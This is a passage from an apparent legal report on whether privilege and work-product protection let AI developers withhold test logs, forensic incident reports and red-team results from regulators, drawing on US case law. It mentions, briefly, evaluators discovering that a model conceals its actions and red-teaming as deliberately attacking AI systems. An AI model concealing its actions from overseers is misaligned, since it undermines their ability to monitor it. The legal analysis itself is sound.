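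The developer has a good claim to privilege over the covering letter. If it wrote "we are worried about the alerts from 3 June, please advise on our liability", the letter is a confidential request for legal advice and the regulator cannot have it. The regulator can still obtain the alerts. It can probably also obtain the date of the letter, because the fact that a client contacted a lawyer is not privileged. That date could matter a good deal if the developer later says it did not realise anything was wrong until August.

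### When the lawyer has chosen or marked the records

The developer's best counterargument is that the lawyer's selection of records can reveal her thinking. If she picks 60 test logs out of 40,000, anyone who learns which 60 can guess what worries her, and perhaps what defence she is planning. *Upjohn* supports this argument. The Court treated the lawyers' interview notes as work product and gave them special protection because what a lawyer chooses to write down reveals how she is thinking. To get the notes, the government would have had to show far more than the usual need and hardship.

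Covington also made a version of this argument, saying that the list of seven clients reflected its lawyers' legal conclusions and that they had compiled it because they expected litigation. Mehta thought the issue could be complicated. But the firm had raised it only briefly, in a footnote and at the hearing, and neither side had argued it properly, so he ordered disclosure without deciding it.

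Even if a court accepted the argument, it would protect the lawyer's selection, and a regulator could still demand the logs themselves. The regulator can request records without referring to that selection, for example by asking for every log from one model's tests in June. The lawyer's 60 logs then arrive among thousands of others, and nobody learns which ones she picked. A demand for "the logs you showed your lawyers" would reveal her selection, so the objection would apply. A court may also cut down a request that is too broad, as Mehta did with the 298 names. Dates, model versions and types of alert are probably the safest criteria, since they are narrow and don't depend on what the lawyer chose.

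The argument has little force for the incident records, because the law firm holds the complete set, which doesn't show which records a lawyer chose. It would also be weaker if the developer had kept only the lawyer's 60 logs and deleted the rest. In *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), which established work-product protection, the Supreme Court allowed a party to obtain essential, unprivileged facts that "remain hidden in an attorney's file". The *Upjohn* Court refused to apply that passage to lawyers' notes of what witnesses had said, but test logs are not notes of that kind.

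A lawyer's annotations should cause less trouble. The firm can produce a clean copy, or black out her comments if the only copy is marked. She can probably withhold her index and her chronology of the incident. The regulator would then have to sort through the evidence itself, which could be slow with thousands of agent transcripts.

### Law firms as escrow holders

A developer could also appoint a law firm as the escrow agent for its weights. The firm would then be storing the weights rather than advising on them, so its claim to privilege would be even weaker than in *Fisher*, where the taxpayers wanted legal advice.

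The law firm would still owe its client a duty of confidentiality. Covington's professional rules forbade it to reveal client secrets, and the local bar counted even a client's identity as a secret. The firm said it had to resist the SEC until it had exhausted its appeals. The duty cannot override a court order, because the rules allow disclosure when the law or a court order requires it. Mehta did not decide whether the SEC's subpoena alone would have been enough.

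A regulator that sends a demand to a law firm should therefore be prepared to go to court. About eighteen months passed between the SEC's subpoena and the deal over the six names, and a delay that long could be serious if the regulator needs to know whether a model still in use is dangerous. The client's consent removes most of this difficulty, as it did for Covington's six clients. A developer that wants its escrow to be useful to regulators could give that consent in the escrow agreement and choose a law firm that will not also defend it.

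## When are tests and investigations commissioned by lawyers protected?

A lawyer might hire a forensic firm to reconstruct an incident, or testers to attack a model and look for weaknesses. American courts often protect the resulting report if its purpose was legal, but they have ordered companies to hand over several such reports, usually because the company would have wanted much the same document without a lawyer. Sending existing records to a lawyer does not protect them.

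### The expert as interpreter

The leading case on outside experts is *United States v. Kovel* (1961), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Louis Kovel, an accountant at a firm of tax lawyers, refused to answer a grand jury's question about a client, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. Judge Henry Friendly, writing for the appeals court, compared him to an interpreter. A client who speaks no English does not lose privilege by bringing someone to translate, and a lawyer may find a set of accounts as hard to follow as a foreign language. But Friendly also wrote that "if the advice sought is the accountant's rather than the lawyer's, no privilege exists". The court set the sentence aside and sent the case back for the trial judge to find out what sort of help the client had wanted.

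Many courts apply that limit strictly. According to McGuireWoods' *The Critical Kovel Doctrine Started With a Goofy Analogy* (2025), privilege covers only outside helpers whom a client needs to communicate with a lawyer, usually translators or interpreters. In 1999 the Second Circuit refused to extend *Kovel* to an investment banker whom a company's tax lawyer had questioned about a proposed deal. The banker had information the lawyer needed, but he was not explaining anything the client had said.

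A forensic analyst who explains a developer's own logs to its lawyer has a role similar to Kovel's, but an evaluator who discovers by experiment that a model conceals its actions is more like the banker, because she is supplying new facts.

Work-product protection often suits technical reports better, because it covers documents prepared by a party's consultants as well as by its lawyers. However, most federal appeals courts refuse it if the company would have produced the document in much the same form without expecting litigation. After a serious incident, an AI developer can usually show that it expected to be sued, but it may struggle to show that this was the reason for the report. A company whose models have broken into someone else's systems needs to know how that happened, whether or not it expects a lawsuit.

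### Work with two purposes

Courts disagree about how important the purpose of getting legal advice must be for attorney-client privilege to apply. In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc* (2014), a former employee had accused a military contractor of defrauding the government and wanted the files of its internal investigation. The trial judge ordered the company to produce them. Defence Department rules required contractors to investigate such allegations, so he thought the company would have investigated even if it hadn't wanted legal advice. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, overruled him. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was enough for legal advice to be "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation (quoted in WilmerHale's *DC Circuit Issues Major Ruling Affirming Broad Applicability of Attorney-Client Privilege*). The decision also protects communications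 with non-lawyers who act as the lawyers' agents in an investigation.

An investigation can be privileged even when it is conducted under a compliance programme required by statute or regulation, according to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Upholds Protection of Attorney-Client Privilege in Internal Investigations*. An AI developer with a legal duty to investigate incidents could therefore still claim privilege over an investigation that its lawyers ran, though it would have to file any legally required report.

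The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, applied a stricter test in *In re Grand Jury* (2021), looking at the primary purpose of each communication. The dispute was over papers that mixed legal advice on tax with the preparation of tax returns. The judges saw some merit in Kavanaugh's approach but left open whether to adopt it because they did not think it would change the result. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in January 2023, two weeks after the argument, without deciding it.

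If a developer reviews an incident mainly to repair its monitoring system, but also to get advice on its liability, the review is probably privileged in Washington, D.C., but may well not be in San Francisco. The FTC can enforce a civil investigative demand wherever the recipient resides, is found or does business, so the agency may have some choice about which test applies, and its home court in Washington would be the less favorable one for obtaining such a review.

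The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, sided with the company in the most recent major appellate decision, *In re FirstEnergy Corp.* (2025). FirstEnergy, a power company, was implicated in the bribery of the speaker of Ohio's House of Representatives, and the company and its board each hired a law firm to investigate. Shareholders suing for fraud requested the investigation files. They argued that the company had really wanted to reassure its auditor and decide whether to fire executives, according to the column *Appeals court halts ‘shockwave’ attorney-client privilege ruling*. The trial judge had ordered broad production of the files because FirstEnergy began the investigations for business advice and later used them for business decisions, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Sixth Circuit Decision on Privilege and Work-Product Protections* (2025) recounts.

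The Sixth Circuit vacated the order before the case ended, which appeals courts rarely do. It held that both privilege and work-product protection applied, and that finding out what happened was part of the lawyers' job. The court wrote that "[t]here is no such thing as legal advice without facts", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations* (2025). No judge on the full court asked for a rehearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Full Sixth Circuit Passes on FirstEnergy Investors’ Info Bid* (2025).

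FirstEnergy's lawyers were investigating possible crimes while the company was dealing with subpoenas, and they advised it on its criminal and civil liability. Forensic firms' reports on how intruders got into a network contain much less legal analysis, and trial judges have been more willing to order companies to produce them.

### Reports on data breaches

Five rulings on data breaches are probably the closest precedents for a forensic report on an AI incident. The courts protected two of the companies' reports but not the other three. A lawyer's involvement cannot explain the difference, because lawyers had hired the expert or signed the contract in all five cases.

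| Case | How the company engaged the expert | Other facts that mattered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (2015) | Lawyers engaged one team from Verizon; a separate Verizon team investigated for the payment-card companies | The first team's job was to inform the lawyers | Mostly protected |
| Experian (2017) | Outside lawyers hired Mandiant, which had worked for Experian before | The company's incident-response team did not get the full report | Protected |
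| Capital One (2020) | Lawyers joined an arrangement that the company already had with Mandiant | Business money paid for the work at first; about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant received the report | Not protected |
| Clark Hill (2021) | Outside lawyers hired Duff & Phelps | The supposed second investigation left little trace; IT staff and the FBI received the report | Not protected |
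| Rutter's (2021) | Outside lawyers hired Kroll | The contract's purpose was to find out whether a breach had happened | Not protected |

Capital One, a bank, had had a contract with the security firm Mandiant since 2015 and had paid it a retainer months before the breach. After the breach, a law firm began directing Mandiant's work, but the services and payment terms stayed the same. The bank first classed the retainer as a "business critical" expense and later moved the cost to its legal budget. The court concluded that Mandiant would have written much the same report even if nobody had threatened to sue.

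An earlier relationship with the expert does not always defeat the claim. Mandiant had also worked for Experian before, but the court still protected its report. The judge reasoned that a company mainly interested in fixing its network would have given the full report to the people fixing it. The plaintiffs also failed to show that they needed the report, because Mandiant had worked from copies of the servers that their own expert could study.

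A former client sued the law firm Clark Hill after hackers obtained his information. The firm claimed that, like Target, it had run two investigations, with its usual security contractor handling the one for business purposes. Judge James Boasberg found no sign that the contractor had produced findings comparable to those of the lawyers' expert, and concluded that the expert had taken the contractor's place. The expert's report included pages of advice on tightening security. Boasberg also rejected the *Kovel* argument because he thought the firm had wanted the expert's knowledge of cybersecurity rather than legal advice from its lawyer.

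Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, failed to protect Kroll's investigation partly because of the wording of its contract with Kroll. The judge thought a company that did not yet know whether it had been hacked could hardly have commissioned the work because of litigation over the hack. The company's own witness had also testified that he was not contemplating lawsuits at the time.

Trial judges decided all five cases, and none of the rulings binds other courts. A regulator can still use them to decide what to request when a developer claims protection: the expert's contract and any earlier one, the invoices, the distribution list, and whatever the engineers produced about the same incident.

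### The Stroz report and the Facebook inquiry

When Uber was negotiating to buy Otto, a self-driving-truck company founded by former Google engineers, lawyers for the two companies hired the forensic firm Stroz Friedberg to examine whether the engineers had kept Google's files. Waymo, Google's sister company, later sued Uber and asked for the report (*Waymo v. Uber*, 2017). Anthony Levandowski, one of the engineers, tried to keep it secret. The courts found that Stroz had not been acting as an agent of his lawyers, and that he could not rely on a shared legal interest with Uber because buyer and seller had been on opposite sides of the negotiation. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, refused to block disclosure. A developer that has a forensic firm examine a start-up's models before buying the start-up might also be unable to keep the firm's report secret.

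Those disputes were between private parties, but Massachusetts's attorney general was acting as a regulator when she demanded the results of Facebook's inquiry into apps that had misused personal data. The inquiry followed the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of users. Facebook argued on appeal that outside lawyers had designed and led the inquiry to provide confidential advice and prepare for litigation. The state's highest court agreed in 2021 that much of the material was work product, since the inquiry went well beyond Facebook's routine policing of apps. But it held that the attorney general had shown enough need to obtain the factual parts, which she could not realistically have reconstructed herself. The court sent the case back for a judge to separate those facts from the lawyers' opinions.

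An AI regulator could make a similar argument if only the developer has the weights and logs. The argument would be weaker if an evaluator already held a usable copy of them, as in the invented case, because the regulator could commission its own analysis and would have less need for the lawyers' report.

### Red-teaming under privilege

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. In 2024 no court had ruled directly on whether privilege covers it, according to *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke. They thought privilege would probably apply if lawyers directed the testing to advise on legal compliance, but warned that this was not guaranteed. For example, lawyers might have testers check a hiring system for bias so that they can advise on discrimination law. Privilege is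 less likely to cover tests of a system's general performance.

Eichen and colleagues recommend copying Target's two tracks, with one team testing for business reasons and another for legal ones. Outside lawyers should hire the second team, the engagement letter should state the legal purpose, and the report should connect each finding to a legal risk. They also recommend using a different vendor for each track, which is more cautious than Target's approach. Law firms already sell such work. DLA Piper has published a white paper on "legal red teaming", and its marketing sheet for retail companies offers testing "under privilege".

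This approach does not suit much of the testing that AI developers do. A developer uses safety tests to decide whether to release a model, to adjust its safeguards and to support its public claims, and it would need these tests even if it never expected a lawsuit. If only the lawyers' team tests whether a model can help someone make a weapon, the developer must either keep the results from most of the engineers who could fix the problem or circulate them and weaken its claim to privilege. Giving the results to an evaluator or a regulator raises the separate problem of waiver.

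As in *Upjohn*, privilege over a red-team report would not cover the underlying facts. Eichen and colleagues point out that this is true even if employees learned of a weakness only from the report. A regulator with access to the model can also attack it again.

### A forensic report on an AI incident

Whether the forensic report in the invented case is protected depends on how the developer commissioned it. Suppose the developer's head of security had the forensic firm on retainer, and a lawyer took over the contract the day after the incident. If the report then went to the engineers with a list of repairs, the developer's position would be much like Capital One's. The developer would have a better claim to protection if its lawyers had hired a new firm to help them answer a threatened lawsuit, while the engineers wrote their own account of the cause. The regulator would then probably get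 the engineers' account, which might contain most of what it wants.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings and suggest changes to its technology, policies and procedures. OpenAI's description mentions no lawyers and claims no privilege. The breach cases suggest that those purposes would make privilege harder to claim, since a company would want that help whether or not anyone sued. But the contract would be better evidence than a sentence in a public report, and lawyers may have commissioned some of the work.

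Even a successful claim over CrowdStrike's work would not cover OpenAI's ordinary records. On June 27, about two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to stop. A regulator could ask for the alert and any record of that decision. OpenAI also reports that on July 5 it took a compromised internal system offline and preserved its storage. Another expert could perhaps examine that storage, much as the plaintiffs' expert could study Experian's servers.

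### When lawyers shape the research

Privilege does not protect communications in which a client seeks a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia applied this crime-fraud exception to Meta's safety research. The District had sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, under D.C. consumer-protection law. Meta handed over four documents and then reclaimed them as privileged.

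The documents were messages between Meta researchers from late 2022 and 2023, when Meta already faced related lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew about teenagers' vulnerabilities, because government investigators could use those passages. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research into harm to teenagers, and the fourth concerned a presentation for executives on harmful content. In October 2025 Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed legal advice to obscure its liability, but she stressed that she had not decided whether it had done so. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

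Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026 and accused Meta of "sleight of hand" in recharacterising the messages, according to Curley's *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (2026). Meta then asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to intervene, and in July the court declined. It would have intervened only if the record had "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" Williams's conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). Her order therefore stands, but the appeals court's decision is a weak endorsement of her reasoning because that test is very hard for a petitioner to meet.

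Two California courts considered the same four documents and upheld Meta's privilege. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) describes the federal ruling. The court accepted that advice to destroy evidence could lose its protection, but found that Meta still had the earlier versions of the study and the slides. It ordered Meta to produce them so that the plaintiffs could see what had changed. If the earlier versions did not exist, the plaintiffs could argue again that the advice was not protected. *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Peter Kang ordered production of an original slide deck but kept the lawyers' messages about it privileged.

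A later ruling in the California litigation may matter more to AI developers because it didn't require any suspicion of fraud. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said in August 2026 that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice and not protected, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She still planned to examine each communication separately, and she upheld privilege over one document that consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion. She added that even if a lawyer's instruction to change a report is privileged, a witness may be able to describe the report as it was before the change. A state judge in Los Angeles, however, had taken the view that advice on the direction of research and on whether to publish it is privileged as long as nobody destroys or conceals the evidence.

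A regulator that suspects lawyers of softening an AI safety report should therefore ask for every version of it. The surviving drafts may show what changed without a dispute over the lawyers' messages. The crime-fraud exception is unlikely to apply to the legal memo in the invented case if the developer only wanted to understand its legal position after the incident. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, an AI copyright case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to apply the exception to a document that Meta created after the alleged crime.

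### Does privilege make companies safer?

In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods studied how companies respond to the breach rulings. They interviewed more than sixty people who deal with cyberattacks, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. Many described lawyers who told forensic firms not to recommend improvements, restricted the firms' contact with the client's staff, and kept the firms' conclusions from most employees. Some lawyers preferred investigators who did not know the client's network, and some would not let investigators write a final report. The researchers concluded that these precautions leave companies, and everyone who might learn from their mistakes, less secure.

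These precautions make sense because Capital One's wide distribution list and Clark Hill's pages of security advice both counted against their claims to protection in court. But interviews can't establish how common each practice is or how many later breaches it caused, and nobody has done a comparable study of AI incidents.

Defenders of privilege reply that companies investigate more honestly when the results will stay confidential. Goldstein and Kutcher (2025) report in *6th Circ. FirstEnergy Ruling Protects Key Legal Privileges* that the Sixth Circuit considered "predictable and certain" rules essential for this reason. In the Meta case, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice argued in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) that lawyers have good reasons to edit drafts, such as when one employee's speculation reads like the company's conclusion.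 They warned that companies will stop asking for such advice if judges treat it as misconduct. Eichen and colleagues see a similar danger in red-teaming, where a company that fears lawsuits has a reason not to record what its testers find.

That reply is persuasive for conversations between lawyers and employees, who may well say less if they expect a regulator to read the notes. It is less persuasive for technical reconstructions, because a developer usually needs one to prevent a recurrence. Still, the study gives regulators a reason to be careful about simply weakening privilege. If some lawyers already avoid written reports because they might be disclosed, more disclosure orders could leave regulators with fewer reports to obtain.

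Schwarcz and his colleagues propose that the law keep incident-response material confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, and require companies to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. Under a similar rule for AI, engineers could read the forensic firm's recommendations without risking their confidentiality, and the regulator would receive a defined set of facts without arguing about who hired the expert.

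## Does sharing protected material with an evaluator or a regulator end the protection?

A developer with a good claim to privilege or work-product protection can waive it by showing the document to someone else. In American federal courts, attorney-client privilege usually ends when the client voluntarily shows a document to almost any outsider, including a regulator. Work-product protection usually ends only when the document reaches an adversary or someone likely to pass it to one. Weights and test logs mostly have neither protection, so waiver matters mainly for legal advice and reports commissioned by lawyers.

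If sharing a document ends its protection, the developer generally loses that protection against everyone, not only the person who saw the document. A regulator may therefore be able to demand a legal memo from the developer after an evaluator has read it, and people suing the developer may be able to get a memo that a regulator has read.

### MIT's legal bills

In 1993 the IRS was checking whether the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) still qualified for its tax exemption, and it asked MIT for law firms' bills and the minutes of certain meetings. MIT blacked out the parts it considered protected. But it had already given the bills, and possibly the minutes, to the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks that military contractors do not overcharge. The IRS asked that agency for its copies, but the agency would not hand them over without MIT's consent, so the IRS served a summons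 on MIT.

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, sided with the IRS in *United States of America v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (1997). Judge Michael Boudin wrote that a client can share legal communications within a "magic circle" of people who help with the consultation, such as secretaries, interpreters and a co-defendant's lawyers, but that the audit agency was outside it. MIT objected that its defence contracts had left it no choice about sharing, and Boudin replied that MIT had chosen to become a contractor. A court would probably reject the same objection from a developer that promises an evaluator access by contract.

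MIT also argued that it and the audit agency had a common interest in the proper payment of its bills. Boudin limited the common-interest exception to allies in a lawsuit or in certain other legal transactions. A developer and an evaluator who both want safe models would have trouble meeting that test.

Three of the minutes may also have contained work product. Boudin held that MIT had lost that protection too, because the audit agency was reviewing MIT's expenses and might have come into dispute with the university. MIT had the burden of proving that it had kept these minutes from the agency, and it could not. A developer that lets evaluators browse its files without recording what they open could have the same problem.

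### What an auditor may see

Company auditors are probably the closest older parallel to AI evaluators. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the IRS wanted an accounting firm's analysis of how much additional tax its client, Amerada Hess, might owe. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a work-product protection that an appeals court had created for auditors. Chief Justice Warren Burger contrasted the lawyer, who is loyal to a client, with the independent auditor, a "public watchdog" whose ultimate allegiance is to creditors, shareholders and investors. He doubted that companies would respond by hiding information from their auditors, since an auditor who lacks information cannot approve the accounts without reservation.

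The D.C. Circuit faced a different problem in *United States of America v. Deloitte LLP* (2010), because the auditor's files also contained the work of the client's lawyers. Dow Chemical was in a tax dispute with the IRS over two partnerships. It had shown its auditor, Deloitte, a memo partly written by an in-house lawyer and a tax opinion from outside lawyers. Dow said Deloitte had insisted on seeing them before it would give the accounts a clean opinion. The government agreed that both were work product but argued that Dow had waived the protection.

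Chief Judge David Sentelle disagreed. The documents concerned a dispute with the IRS, and Deloitte could not be Dow's opponent in that kind of case. MIT's auditors, by contrast, worked for the government department most likely to dispute its expenses. Deloitte was not a conduit to the IRS either, because accountants' professional code forbade it to disclose confidential client information without consent, and Dow could reasonably expect it to keep the papers to itself. Sentelle gave little weight to the code's exception for enforceable subpoenas, since Deloitte could refuse to comply and let Dow argue in court that the documents were protected, which is what happened.

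Deloitte had also written a memo of a 1993 meeting at which Dow, its lawyers and its auditors discussed possible litigation. Sentelle held that the lawyers' thoughts could remain protected even though the auditor wrote them down. He sent the memo back for the trial judge to read privately, since it might also contain unprotected material. By the same reasoning, an evaluator's notes might be partly protected if they record what the developer's lawyers said about an expected lawsuit. The evaluator's own opinion of the model would be much more like the papers in *Arthur Young*.

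### Is a publishing evaluator like Deloitte?

A private evaluator is unlikely to oppose the developer in a lawsuit over an AI incident. A government testing body would be more like MIT's auditors if its department might sue the developer.

It is harder to say whether an evaluator is a conduit, because part of its job is to publish what it finds. But auditors also publish their conclusions, and Sentelle thought they could do so without revealing everything they had read. So publishing findings probably doesn't by itself make an evaluator a conduit, and a judge would look at what the evaluator is allowed to do with the particular document. A clause forbidding the evaluator to disclose legal material without the developer's consent would put it in a position similar to Deloitte's.

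Weaker promises may not be enough. The D.C. Circuit had previously found it inadequate to promise confidentiality "to the extent possible" or merely to promise notice before releasing documents. A clause that only required an evaluator to warn the developer about a legal demand would have the same weakness. The developer's claim would also be weaker if the contract let the evaluator take the document to a regulator whenever it was worried.

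Evaluators have no established equivalent of the accountants' code, so a developer would have to rely almost entirely on the contract. Sentelle was also influenced by auditors' leverage over companies. He worried that companies would seek less legal advice, or be less candid with their auditors, if they lost protection for the material they disclosed. This reasoning applies less strongly to an AI developer that invites an evaluator in and sets the terms.

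Even a strict contract would probably preserve protection only for work product. Sentelle repeated the usual rule that voluntary disclosure waives attorney-client privilege. A developer is safest if it doesn't share legal advice with evaluators.

### Material typed into an AI service

The same question arises when someone gives material to an outside AI service. In the Heppner case, Judge Rakoff found that the defendant's exchanges with Claude were not confidential. He also refused work-product protection because Heppner had created the material "on his own volition" rather than at his lawyers' direction, according to Mondaq.

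A New York state judge took a more protective view in *Assini v. Hayward* in June 2026. The plaintiffs had subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and answers that John Recchio, a defendant representing himself, had used to prepare his filings. The judge quashed the subpoena, according to National Law Review's *New York Court Recognizes Work-Product Protection for AI Prompts and Outputs* (2026). He followed a federal ruling from Colorado that people can reasonably expect some privacy when they use AI tools, even though they know a company collects and stores what they type.

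Both decisions came from trial courts, and the cases differ in that Heppner had lawyers and faced criminal charges. *Assini* fits the ordinary work-product rule fairly well, since the company running a chatbot is rarely the user's opponent in the lawsuit. It would help a developer less if an employee pasted a lawyer's memo into a public chatbot, because attorney-client privilege depends on confidentiality.

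### Can a developer show a document only to a regulator?

Selective waiver would let a company show a privileged document to a regulator and still withhold it from everyone else. The Eighth Circuit accepted the idea in a single paragraph of *Diversified Industries, Inc. v. Meredith* (1978). Diversified had given the SEC a report and a memo by its lawyers in response to a subpoena. The judges feared that companies would stop hiring independent lawyers to investigate wrongdoing if giving such papers to the SEC also opened them to private litigants.

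Other federal appeals courts have been almost unanimous in rejecting this. The Third Circuit did so in *Westinghouse Electric Corporation v. the Republic of the Philippines* (1991). Westinghouse's lawyers had investigated whether the company bribed officials to win a contract for a nuclear power plant. They showed the SEC a report, which the agency agreed not to keep. The Justice Department later agreed to read files at the lawyers' office without keeping copies, and promised that this would not count as a waiver. Judge Edward Becker still held that Westinghouse had waived both protections, so the Philippine government could have the documents for its lawsuit. The "clean rooms" and supervised laptops that developers use with evaluators may protect trade secrets, but Becker's ruling suggests they would not preserve privilege in a document shown to a regulator.

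Qwest, a telephone company, gave the SEC and the Justice Department over 220,000 pages of protected documents and withheld another 390,000. The agencies signed confidentiality agreements but kept the right to disclose the documents whenever the law or their own duties required it. Some became evidence in a criminal trial, and the Justice Department had not tracked where the others went. In *In re Qwest Communications International Inc.* (2006), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit refused to block an order giving the documents to investors who were suing the company. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision that November (McGrath and Cross, 2006, *The Supreme Court Declines to Review Qwest on "Selective Waiver"*).

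The Ninth Circuit's *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (2012) is probably the most important decision for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both based in California. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer and producer in a dispute over the rights to Superman, wanted prosecutors to investigate a former employee who had taken his files. The prosecutors issued a subpoena for the files and promised in a letter not to pass them to private parties unless the law or a court required it, and Toberoff handed them over. DC Comics, which was suing him, then asked for everything he had given the prosecutors. Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain ruled for DC Comics, despite Toberoff's argument that he was the victim of the crime. He also held that a subpoena does not by itself make disclosure involuntary if the recipient faces no threat of contempt. A developer that receives a demand for a privileged memo should therefore object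 before handing anything over.

### The policy argument

Judge Danny Boggs made the best-known case for selective waiver in a 2002 Sixth Circuit dissent, which Judge Michael Murphy discusses at length in the *Qwest* ruling. Boggs argued that without it, companies will usually keep privileged documents from everyone, so the government would lose evidence it could not get otherwise and private litigants would gain nothing. The *Westinghouse* judges rejected selective waiver but conceded that a private litigant is no worse off when a company shows privileged documents to an agency.

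Murphy replied that the privilege exists to encourage frank talk between clients and lawyers, not to help investigators. Selective waiver might discourage that talk, because employees would know that their employer could give their words to the government with less risk to itself. Judges have also thought it unfair for a company to choose which of its opponents may see a document. O'Scannlain pointed out that a confidentiality agreement signed years after the legal advice can hardly have encouraged anyone to speak frankly at the time.

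The strongest evidence against Boggs's prediction is Qwest's own behaviour. The company handed over 220,000 pages even though investors were already suing it and nearly every appeals court to consider selective waiver had rejected the doctrine. The Justice Department, which stood to benefit from selective waiver, took no position when the court asked for its view. But companies under criminal investigation have unusually strong reasons to please prosecutors. Business groups told the court that prosecutors now routinely expected companies to waive privilege, though Murphy found no evidence in the record that this had happened to Qwest. A developer considering a voluntary request from an AI testing agency would be under much less pressure, so Boggs's prediction seems more plausible in that case.

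Protection can sometimes survive disclosure to the government. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighbouring states, has let a company keep its lawyers' opinions protected after such disclosure. The Second Circuit declined to adopt a rule that disclosure always ends work-product protection, and mentioned an explicit confidentiality agreement as a possible exception. The company in that case had only marked its memo for confidential treatment under the freedom-of-information law, and the SEC had not promised to keep it secret, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Selective Waiver and Privilege in the Southern District of New York*.

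Waiver can also help a regulator. Chrysler gave a computer tape to people who were suing it, under an agreement that this would not waive any protection. Federal prosecutors later asked the plaintiffs for the tape. In 1988 the Eighth Circuit, which had created selective waiver, held that Chrysler had lost work-product protection for the tape by giving it to the plaintiffs.

### What Rule 502 settles

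Congress did not adopt selective waiver when it enacted Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence in 2008. An early draft would have let companies disclose protected material to the federal government without waiving protection against private parties. The Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body, dropped that provision, according to McGuireWoods. The official statement of congressional intent says the rule gives courts no basis for letting parties agree to selective waiver with an investigating agency.

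The rule limits how far a waiver extends, so a company that discloses one protected document to a federal agency does not normally lose protection for every other document on the same subject. The main exception, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Demise of Subject Matter Waiver*, is intentional disclosure that is selective, misleading and unfair. Accidental disclosure is not a waiver if the company took reasonable care to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it.

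Under Rule 502(d), a federal court can order that disclosing protected material in connection with a case before that court does not waive the protection, in that case or any other. McGuireWoods' *The Strange History of Rule 502 and Selective Waivers* explains that such an order can protect a company that hands over privileged files during a lawsuit, however careless the company was. A private agreement offers much weaker protection. The Evidence Rules Committee, which drafted the rule, took the view that parties can agree between themselves on the effect of disclosure but cannot bind anyone else without a court order. An agency that is still investigating may have no case in court, and therefore no judge who could issue the order.

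### Exceptions for banks and cyberattacks

Banking law contains the broadest exception. Under section 1828(x) of title 12 of the U.S. Code, a permanent provision that Congress enacted in 2006, anyone may give information to a federal, state or foreign banking supervisor in the course of supervision and still claim privilege against others. Congress added the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2012. The provision would not help an AI developer dealing with the FTC or the SEC, since neither is a banking supervisor.

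The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has a narrower exception for companies that give the federal government technical signs of an attack or details of defensive measures. Its protections lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed them for months at a time, so a developer has to check that they were in force on the day it shared something. Material shared while the protections were in force stays protected after they expire.

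A company that reports a cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) under a 2022 law does not waive privilege by doing so. The law also keeps the report, and documents written solely to prepare it, out of court. Compulsory reporting depends on a final rule. CISA proposed the rule in 2024, then delayed the final version and set a target of May 2026. The law is aimed at critical infrastructure, and a model's dangerous behaviour inside its developer's laboratory might not be a reportable cyber incident. The law also does not protect the underlying logs.

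### After the regulator has the material

Confidentiality rules restrict what an agency may publish but do not make a document privileged. The FTC Act exempts material from freedom-of-information requests if a company produced it under compulsory process in a law-enforcement investigation or volunteered it in place of that process. The FTC may still use the material in its own cases, give it to Congress, and share it with other law-enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential. One developer's file could therefore reach several state attorneys general without becoming public.

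If no special statute applies, a developer would usually rely on the Freedom of Information Act's fourth exemption, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that information qualifies at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. Unpublished test logs should often meet that standard. Agencies can also be reluctant to release their own documents on AI testing. The White House's cyber office refused to give a non-profit key records on the government's voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

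Someone suing the developer can often bypass the regulator by asking the developer for copies of whatever it gave the regulator, as Qwest's investors did. The plaintiff's lawyers will normally get the copies even under a protective order.

### The memo and the forensic report

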